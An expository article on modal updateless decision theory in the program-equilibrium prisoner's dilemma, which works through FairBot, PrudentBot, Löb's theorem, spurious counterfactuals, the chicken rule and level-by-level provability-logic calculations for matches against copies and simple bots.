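# Modal updateless agents in the prisoner's dilemma against copies, equivalent programs, FairBot and PrudentBot

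## What is the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can prove things about each other?

A modal updateless agent, usually shortened to modal UDT, is an idealised computer program that chooses an action by looking for proofs of the form "if I do this, that outcome follows". It is named after updateless decision theory (UDT) and the modal logic that describes what such a program can prove. Decision theorists test it and rival designs in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where both players are programs that can read each other's source code before moving. Whether it cooperates depends on which facts about the two programs can be proved.

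In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Play D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

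Defection is the standard recommendation in game theory, mainly because it is *dominant*, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Howard adds two weaker arguments. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone, and defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might yield 0. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

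In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for the opposite conclusion. It says that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason their way to the same move, so they will get either 2 each or 1 each, and a rational player should pick C. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". The dominance argument compares a player's two options while holding the other player's move fixed, whereas this argument lets the other player's move change along with one's own. It is hard to say which comparison is right for human players, partly because "very similar to me" is so vague, but this vagueness goes away for programs.

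### When the players are programs

Howard imagined a tournament in which the players are computer programs. Each program receives the text of its opponent's program as input and plays every other entrant once. Programs may remember earlier games, with the stored data counted as part of the program, but Howard's result does not depend on memory. He credits the idea of letting players read each other's programs to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (whole numbers that encode a text) written on their foreheads.

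The dominance argument suggests entering a program that always defects. Howard's own entry, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. It recognises its own text by a standard trick, which is to carry a quoted copy of part of itself and rebuild the whole from that. Howard printed a working example in 37 lines of BASIC.

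In a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect, every program plays nine games. Each defector gets 1 per game, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered just before his own went to print.

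The dominance argument still holds for moves, but people entering the tournament choose programs, and an opposing CliqueBot's move depends on which program they choose. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium because each gets 2, while a player who submitted a different text would face a CliqueBot that defects and would get at most 1.

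Tennenholtz also proved a broader theorem, that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are therefore also in program equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 each. Programs can cooperate in equilibrium, but the concept doesn't establish whether a sensibly designed program would.

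CliqueBot defects against programs that play the same way but are written slightly differently. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of his program produces a second program that also recognises itself, but the two always defect against each other. Adding a comment to the code has the same effect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the game, so that programs could differ in everything else. One could also supply a list of approved opponents. Both fixes require someone to decide in advance which texts count as friendly. A better program would work out how an unfamiliar opponent will behave.

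Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never reach a decision. If program A simulates program B, and B works by simulating A, then A must simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation has finished by then, and defects if it has not. This program always produces a move, but prediction then depends on which program runs longer, and for every such program there is another with a larger N that can predict it.

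### What arithmetic can prove about programs

Proofs can avoid the regress, because we can often prove what a program will do without running it. Barasz and colleagues built their programs on this idea. FairBot, the simplest interesting one, cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. We have to specify what counts as a proof before we can work out what two FairBots do against each other.

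The standard choice is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and with induction it proves that a + b = b + a for all numbers. Since numbers can encode text, PA also proves facts about programs. For example, "This program outputs D on that input" can be written as a very long statement about numbers.

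Proofs can also be encoded as numbers, so "there is a PA proof of P" is itself a claim about numbers, written □P. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) stresses that "PA proves P" is a statement we make from outside the system, while □P is a sentence that can appear as a line inside a PA proof. If PA proves P, it also proves □P, because PA can check any finite proof. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves □(2 + 2 = 4).

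The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

This matters even for DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "DefectBot cooperates", so proving that this statement has no proof would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

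Adding the missing assumption as an axiom solves this. PA+1 is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and it proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PA+2 adds the statement that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. We need no new symbol for provability in these stronger systems, because PA+1 proves P exactly when PA proves "¬□⊥ → P", which means "if PA is consistent, then P".

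The result that does most of the work in what follows is Löb's theorem, from 1955:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those P that it also proves, even though all of PA's theorems are in fact true. When P is ⊥, the conditional becomes ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

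Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add ¬P to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□P, which means that PA has no proof of P. If PA has no proof of P, then adding ¬P to it causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. PA with ¬P added is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

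Gödel worked with a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable", and Leon Henkin asked about the sentence "this sentence is provable". Löb's theorem implies that Henkin's sentence is provable and true, which is odd because it seems that the sentence could just as well be false and unprovable. PA proves that if the sentence is provable then it is true, because that is what the sentence states, and by Löb's theorem PA therefore proves the sentence itself. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to the theorem MIRI announced in *New report* in 2015, writes that decision theorists care about it because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm "considers its own output as part of the universe".

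### Three simple players and an oracle

With these tools the first three programs have exact definitions.

- CooperateBot always cooperates.
- DefectBot always defects.
- FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This follows from FairBot's definition if PA proves only true statements about what programs do, which we assume from here on.

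These programs can't be run as defined, because they may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. For example, FairBot playing against DefectBot would search through all possible PA proofs for one that DefectBot cooperates, and since there is none, it would never stop. *Modal combat*, an entry in the online mathematics reference Arbital, therefore gives the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given computation ever stops. A player can use it to determine whether a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues instead treat each player as a formula of arithmetic, which "cooperates" if the formula is true of the whole numbers. Both approaches give the same results. There are also versions that can be run because they limit the length of proofs, though the limit adds complications.

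### Working out a match level by level

Someone without the players' oracle can still work out what the players will do, using only pencil and paper. The method comes from *provability logic*, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), which reduces arithmetic to statements built from □, ⊥ and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) explains the underlying notions of rank and trace, and Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies the method to small cases.

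Imagine a sequence of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level every statement is either true or false, by these rules:

1. ⊥ is false at every level, and the ordinary connectives work as usual within a level.
2. □P is true at level n if P is true at every level below n.
3. The real truth value of a statement is the one it settles on and keeps as the levels go up.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so rule 2 makes every □ statement true there, even □⊥. Level 0 therefore corresponds to supposing that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The calculation uses this supposition only as a starting point.

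The method also shows how strong a system must be to prove a given statement. PA proves a statement if it holds at every level from 0 on, and PA+n proves it if it holds at every level from n on. The statement ¬□⊥ fails at level 0 but holds at every level from 1 on. This matches Gödel's theorem, by which ¬□⊥ is true and provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to ¬□G, is a circular case. At level 0, □G is true, so G is false. At level 1, □G is false because G failed at level 0, so G is true. □G remains false and G remains true at every later level, but G is not provable in PA. ¬□⊥ has the same pattern of truth values, and PA proves the two sentences equivalent.

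G can be defined in terms of itself because it appears in its own definition only inside a □, and the truth of a □ statement at any level depends only on lower levels. The same holds for a match between two players whose moves depend only on what is provable, so row n of the table depends only on the rows above it. The method doesn't cover CliqueBot, whose move depends on its opponent's text rather than on provable facts about what the opponent does.

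A □ statement starts true at level 0 and can change only once, to false. So once two neighbouring rows agree on every □ statement in the problem, all later rows will agree with them too, and we can stop. With two or three □ statements, the table settles within two or three levels.

In a game between two FairBots, A stands for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". By FairBot's definition, A is equivalent to □B, and B is equivalent to □A.

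| Level | □A | □B | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | true | true | C | C |

At level 0, both □ statements are true automatically, so both players cooperate. This makes A and B true at level 0, the only level below level 1, so □A and □B are true at level 1 and both players cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so the FairBots cooperate at every level. This means that they actually cooperate and that PA proves it.

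Löb's theorem gives the same answer directly. Vladimir Slepnev first found the argument, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues present it as follows. From the two definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves "A and B". Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked cooperation of this kind in the proof assistant Lean.

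The table helps show that Löb's theorem follows by induction on levels. Suppose □P → P is true at every level. At level 0, □P is true automatically, so P is true there. That makes □P true at level 1, so P is true at level 1 too, and so on for every higher level.

Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots cooperate, rather than both defecting for lack of a proof, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The result is reversed for two programs that each defect exactly when PA proves that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise. At level 0 every □ statement is true, including "PA proves that the other defects", so both defect. At level 1 that statement is still true, since both defected at level 0, so both defect again, and the same happens at every later level. Like FairBots, these programs match their opponent's provable behaviour, but they end up with 1 each.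 The outcome therefore depends on what a program does when it finds no proof.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's table has a wrinkle that will matter a good deal. Here B is "DefectBot cooperates", which is false at every level.

| Level | □B | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot settles on defection, as it should, and both players get 1. But because FairBot cooperates at level 0, PA does not prove that it defects against DefectBot, though PA+1 does. The reason is the same as in the earlier point about DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects requires ruling out any proof that DefectBot cooperates, and that requires assuming that PA is consistent.

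### PrudentBot

FairBot's one obvious shortcoming is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which would cooperate regardless. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates back and gets 2, when it could have defected and gotten 3.

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is wrong to cooperate with CooperateBot, though some readers will approve of it. They think the word "agent" tempts people to treat CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something that would put its host in hospital, but it "chooses" not to. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. They call the example facetious, but it fairly illustrates that many things act the same way whatever we do, and that we gain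 nothing by rewarding them for it.

Their improved design is PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The second, □(¬□⊥ → the opponent defects against DefectBot), tests whether the opponent is at all discriminating. CooperateBot never defects, so the conditional inside the brackets is true only where ¬□⊥ is false, which is at level 0. CooperateBot therefore meets the second condition at levels 0 and 1 but fails it from level 2 on.

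| Level | Conditional in brackets | □ of that conditional | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

PrudentBot settles on D and gets 3. It takes PA+2 to prove that it will, since its defection holds only from level 2 on.

FairBot always meets PrudentBot's second condition. It defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, and at level 0 the conditional is true because ¬□⊥ is false there, so the conditional holds at every level. PrudentBot's move therefore depends only on its first condition, and the match has the same table as FairBot against FairBot, with cooperation at every level. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, because it too defects against DefectBot from level 1 on.

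PrudentBot's second condition uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would cooperate with FairBot at level 0 and defect from level 1 on. FairBot would start defecting one level later, and each would get a payoff of 1. Barasz and colleagues note that this variant would also fail to cooperate with itself.

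The settled results for all four programs are below, with the payoff going to the program named at the left of the row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but its definition is slightly awkward because it refers to DefectBot, a third program that isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program needs something of this kind if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a program's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. FairBot and CooperateBot then both cooperate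 with the program at every level, so its move must be the same against both, and it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

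## How does a modal updateless agent choose between cooperating and defecting?

FairBot and PrudentBot are programs designed only for the prisoner's dilemma, whereas modal UDT is a general decision procedure. Given a description of a situation and a ranking of the possible outcomes, it looks for proofs about where each of its actions would lead. To find out what it does in the prisoner's dilemma, we have to put the game into the procedure and simplify the result. We first explain why the procedure is structured as it is, because the most obvious version fails at a much easier problem.

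### Spurious counterfactuals

Let the agent be a program A inside a larger program U, the "universe", which runs A and returns a payoff. A can read the source code of both programs. For each action, the obvious version of A searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A takes this action, U returns this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it found.

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So for any action that A does not take, "if A takes this action, U returns 0" is true, and so is the same statement with a million in place of 0. If PA can prove that A does not take the action, it can prove all of these statements too. Decision theorists call them *spurious counterfactuals*. They seem to describe the action's consequences, but they are true only because A does not take it.

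Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how they can make an agent choose the worse option in the 5-and-10 problem. A can take 5 or take 10, and U pays whatever A takes. Suppose that when A considers taking 10, it looks for a proof that the payoff would be 0 before it looks for any other. Write T for "A takes 10". PA proves from U's code that T leads to a payoff of 10, so it can prove that T leads to 0 only by proving that T is false. If PA proves that T is false, A compares 0 with 5 and takes 5. If not, A finds the correct payoff and takes 10. So A takes 5 exactly when □¬T is true, and we can work out the rest level by level.

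| Level | □¬T | A takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 5 |
| 1 | true | 5 |
| 2 | true | 5 |

At level 0 every □ statement is true, so A takes 5. That makes T false at level 0, so □¬T is true at level 1 and A takes 5 again. The same happens at every higher level. So A takes 5, and PA proves that it does. Every statement A relied on was true and had a valid proof.

Benson-Tilsen reaches the same result through Löb's theorem. PA proves that if "A takes 5" is provable, then A takes 5, so PA proves that A takes 5. This argument works only if PA can establish which proof A would find first, so the failure comes from A having too much information about its own search.

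Making the agent check its proofs doesn't help. Slepnev gave an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. The universe pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program searches for a proof of the claim "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5" and gives any proof it finds to the agent, which acts on it if it is valid. If a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. The claim is then true, because action 1 does pay 5 and the part about other actions is vacuously true when the agent doesn't take them. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that the claim is true if provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the claim.

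Slepnev's program is malicious, but he notes that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays 10. A straightforward proof that 10 is available has to include the steps of that computation, but the spurious proof doesn't, so it can be short. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs could then find the spurious proof first.

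### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev had published a fix the year before, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent uses a halting oracle to find out whether PA proves a given statement, and it proceeds in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
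3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had stated it that April as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The agent never uses the chicken rule, assuming PA proves nothing false. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. But because the rule is in the code, PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions, which it would have to do for a spurious counterfactual to arise.

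In Slepnev's test case, Newcomb's problem, the agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's program the universe "predicts" by running the agent, so PA can prove from the universe's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields $42. Together, the two proofs about one box would imply that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, contradicting what PA had proved. PA therefore has no proof of the $42 claim. The same argument excludes every other wrong payoff, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

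Readers of Slepnev's post suggested other ways to screen out spurious counterfactuals. One was to ignore "if P, then Q" when there is a shorter proof that P is false. The objection was that someone could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's choice would depend on details of the proof system that nobody knows how to reason about. Another was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. This would work only if all copies of the agent randomised together, which isn't realistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

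The chicken rule suits the prisoner's dilemma better. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, observes that the rule only has to stop PA from proving statements such as "I cooperate". PA may still be able to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and an agent needs such conditional statements to work out that cooperating leads to a better outcome.

Step 2 is more of an obstacle because the agent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma depends on another program's move, and PA may be unable to prove what that program does if the agent cooperates. Slepnev's instruction for such cases is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He said in the discussion that such universes often arise from games with several players who aren't symmetric, and that he had no good solution for them.

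Benson-Tilsen objects instead that the agent seems to undermine its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule. But Benson-Tilsen's main result suggests that simple agents of this kind need something like it.

The agent in this result goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one that PA proves would follow. The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the agent records a wrong payoff, PA must have proved two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent must have stopped at the first one on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on where each list starts. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is guaranteed to take the best action,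 whatever the true payoffs are, only if every list starts with a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff. In the 5-and-10 problem above, the list for taking 10 started with 0.

### The modal version

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, rebuilt the agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014). His simplest example is an agent that acts exactly when PA proves "if I act, then O" for some desired outcome O. If O is "the agent acts", the statement is trivial to prove, so the agent acts. If O is "the agent does not act", the statement amounts to "I do not act". The agent then acts at level 0 and at no later level, so it settles on not acting and O is again true. The agent fails to bring about O only when O is false regardless.

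Slepnev calls this "logical causality". The action and the outcome are both fixed statements of arithmetic, so neither causes the other in the ordinary sense, but the agent's choice still depends on what would make O true. Abram Demski, another decision theorist, objected in a comment that the name suggests the method can reason about any mathematical supposition, such as π being 3, when it deals only with suppositions about the agent's own actions.

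With more actions and outcomes, Slepnev's agent collects every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It picks the statement with the best outcome and takes the action named there, using a fixed order to break ties. Fallenstein put the same procedure in a form that is easier to apply:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that an action leads to exactly this outcome, take that action and stop.
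3. If there is no proof for any action and outcome, take a default action.

In what follows, the default is the first action in the order.

Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn programs like this into formulas. The universe can run the agent to determine its action, but if the agent also ran the universe, neither program would finish. The agent has to reason about the universe through proofs instead, so every statement about the universe in its formula is inside a □, as the level-by-level method requires.

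The tutorial's example is in effect the 5-and-10 problem. The agent first checks whether PA proves that taking 10 yields 10. PA does, so the agent takes 10. If its list had the actions in the opposite order, the agent would first check whether PA proves that taking 5 yields 10, which PA can prove only by proving that the agent doesn't take 5. The agent would then take 5 at level 0 and 10 at every later level, so it would still get 10.

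The procedure has no separate chicken rule. Fallenstein explained that the 2011 agent needed one because it searched for only one payoff per action. The modal agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, checking every action, as Benson-Tilsen's result requires. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action. Then PA also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent is sure to take some action that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't take the one PA has ruled out, so it must take another.

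This means PA can still prove spurious counterfactuals, but only in cases where the agent gets the best outcome anyway. Slepnev first wrote that they were unprovable, but agreed when Fallenstein corrected this in a comment. Demski described the search as containing "a sort of chicken rule".

### What "updateless" means here

The term "updateless" comes from Wei Dai's original 2009 theory. As Benson-Tilsen describes it, Dai's agent chooses among *policies*, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff and then follows it. It is "updateless" because it doesn't update on what it has observed and then look for the best action.

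Modal UDT has nothing to observe in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a policy is a single action. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals (statements about what would follow if a program's output were different) as separate insights. Modal UDT uses only logical counterfactuals here.

Modal UDT takes the whole match as given, including the opponent's source code, and considers only its own move in that match. If the opponent's code were instead treated as an observation, a policy would assign a move to every possible opponent, and the agent could consider how its treatment of one opponent affects what others do.

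### The rules for the prisoner's dilemma

Let X be "the agent cooperates" and Y be "its opponent cooperates". A payoff of 3 then means "not X and Y".

To start with, the agent checks whether PA proves that defecting leads to a payoff of 3. The statement is "if not X, then not X and Y", which is equivalent to "X or Y". The agent also checks whether cooperating leads to 3, which is impossible, since only a defector can get 3. PA can prove it only by proving that the agent doesn't cooperate, so this check is □(not X). The other checks simplify in the same way:

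| Payoff | Check for D | Check for C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | □(X or Y) | □(not X) |
| 2 | □X | □(X implies Y) |
| 1 | □(Y implies X) | □(not X) |
| 0 | □X | □(X implies not Y) |

The *defect-first* version goes through each row from left to right. We can leave out both □X checks, because if PA proves X it also proves "X or Y", and the agent will already have defected. We can also leave out both □(not X) checks. If PA proves "not X", it also proves "X implies Y", which makes the agent cooperate in any case. This leaves five lines:

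- D if □(X or Y);
- otherwise C if □(X implies Y);
- otherwise D if □(Y implies X);
- otherwise C if □(X implies not Y);
- otherwise D.

The agent defects if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate even if the agent defects. Failing that, it cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate if the agent cooperates. Failing that, it defects if PA proves that the opponent will defect if the agent defects.

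The *cooperate-first* version goes through each row from right to left, and its default is C. It starts with □(not X), which we can no longer leave out because the next check would make the agent defect. The check for a payoff of 0 now makes no difference, since the agent cooperates whether or not it finds that proof.

- C if □(not X);
- otherwise D if □(X or Y);
- otherwise C if □(X implies Y);
- otherwise D if □(Y implies X);
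- otherwise C.

PA never proves that either version cooperates, whatever the opponent is. If PA proved X, it would also prove "X or Y", and the agent would defect. So when modal UDT cooperates, PA can't prove that it does, as Nesov's account of the chicken rule requires.

Near the end of its rules, the defect-first version cooperates if PA proves that cooperating yields 0 and the agent has found no proof of anything better. This is a mistake, because defecting always yields at least 1. The agent makes it because it looks for proofs of exact payoffs, and PA may be unable to prove whether defecting yields 1 or 3. The cooperate-first version, also near the end of its rules, can cooperate without having found any proof.

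### Looking for lower bounds

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Demski suggested a change that removes this problem, though he meant it to solve a different one. In complicated situations, an agent often can't work out the exact expected value of an action, so he proposed that it look for lower bounds instead and otherwise choose as before.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent following this suggestion looks for proofs that an action yields at least 3, then at least 2, then at least 1. The checks for 3 are the same as before. A payoff of at least 2 means that the opponent cooperates, so the check for C is again □(X implies Y), while the check for D is □(X or Y), which the agent has already tried. Defecting always yields at least 1, so the search ends there. With D listed first, the *lower-bound version* has three lines:

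- D if □(X or Y);
- otherwise C if □(X implies Y);
- otherwise D.

This version is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate if it does. A commenter on the online announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues had already proposed the same rule in 2013 as an alternative to PrudentBot, and calculated that it is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot.

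### Against CooperateBot and DefectBot

The two simplest opponents show how the versions differ. The results below come from applying the level-by-level method to the rules above, not from a published table.

CooperateBot cooperates at every level, so Y and "X or Y" are always true. The defect-first and lower-bound versions therefore defect from level 0 onward. They get 3, and PA proves that they defect. The cooperate-first version takes one level longer because it checks □(not X) first.

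| Level | □(not X) | □(X or Y) | Cooperate-first | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | D | C |
| 2 | false | true | D | C |

The agent cooperates at level 0, which makes □(not X) false at every later level, so it defects from level 1 on. The agent also gets a payoff of 3, but proving that it defects requires PA+1.

The defect-first version's match with CooperateBot contains a harmless spurious counterfactual of the kind Fallenstein described. PA proves that the agent defects, so it also proves "if the agent cooperates, it gets 3". The agent never acts on this because it checks defection first and finds a proof that defecting yields 3.

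DefectBot defects at every level, so Y is always false. "X or Y" is then equivalent to X, "X implies Y" is equivalent to "not X", and "Y implies X" is always true. The defect-first version changes its move twice before settling:

| Level | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | Defect-first | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | D | D |
| 1 | false | true | true | C | D |
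| 2 | false | false | true | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | true | D | D |

The agent defects at level 0, which makes "X implies Y" true there. So at level 1 it counts as provable that DefectBot will cooperate if the agent does, and the agent cooperates. By acting on this spurious counterfactual, the agent makes it false at level 1. From level 2 on, □(X implies Y) is false and "Y implies X" is provable, so the agent defects and both players get 1.

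The lower-bound version makes the same moves at every level. From level 2 on, it defects because neither of its checks succeeds.

The cooperate-first version settles one level sooner:

| Level | □(not X) | □(X or Y) | □(X implies Y) | □(Y implies X) | Cooperate-first | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | D | D |
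| 3 | false | false | false | true | D | D |

The agent cooperates at level 0, as it always does. At level 1, it defects because its cooperation at level 0 makes "X or Y" count as provable. From level 2 on, it defects because "Y implies X" is provable, and it also gets 1.

All three versions defect against DefectBot in the end. PA+1 proves this for the cooperate-first version, but the other two cooperate at level 1, so proving that they defect takes PA+2. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that PA+1 proves will defect against DefectBot, a test that only the cooperate-first version passes.

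## Does the agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself?

Each of the three versions of modal UDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself, so both players get 2. PA can't prove that it will, even though the agent chooses its move by looking for PA proofs. The match results below again come from applying the level-by-level method to the agent's rules.

Both players run the same source code and receive that code as input, so they carry out the same computation. This assumes that the game doesn't label one of them as the row player. The sentences X ("the agent cooperates") and Y ("its opponent cooperates") are therefore the same, and we can replace Y with X in the rules. Both players get 2 if X is true and 1 if it is false, and no other outcome is possible.

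The agent's checks become much simpler:

| Check | Against a copy |
|---|---|
| □(X or Y) | □X |
| □(X implies Y) | always true |
| □(Y implies X) | always true |

The agent and its copy are the same program, so "if the agent cooperates, its copy cooperates" has the form "X implies X". PA proves this tautology whatever the agent does. The proof is an exact form of the argument that Rapoport discussed in the 1960s. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard, who compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum.

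The agent will cooperate on the strength of this proof unless one of its earlier checks succeeds.

### The defect-first and lower-bound versions

The defect-first version first checks whether PA proves "X or Y", which is now just X, and defects if it does. Otherwise, the next check succeeds automatically and the agent cooperates, so it never reaches its remaining rules. Therefore X holds exactly when PA does not prove X.

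| Level | □X | Defect-first | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | D | D |
| 1 | false | C | C |
| 2 | false | C | C |

The agent defects at level 0, which makes □X false at every later level, so it cooperates from level 1 on.

X has the same definition as Gödel's sentence, so it has the same solution: X is true exactly when PA is consistent. This is the only solution because, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, if a sentence appears in its own definition only inside a □, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent.

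We can also find the agent's move without using levels. PA never proves that modal UDT cooperates, whatever the opponent is, so the first check fails and the agent cooperates.

The lower-bound version has the same first two rules, so it makes the same moves at every level.

### The cooperate-first version

The cooperate-first version starts with an extra check and cooperates if PA proves that it doesn't cooperate. If that check fails, it defects if PA proves X, and otherwise it cooperates because of the tautology.

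| Level | □(not X) | □X | Cooperate-first | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | C | C |
| 3 | false | false | C | C |

The agent cooperated at the only level below level 1, so at level 1 its cooperation counts as provable and it defects. From level 2 on, the lower levels include both a C and a D, so neither move counts as provable and the agent cooperates. Therefore, X is true exactly when either PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent.

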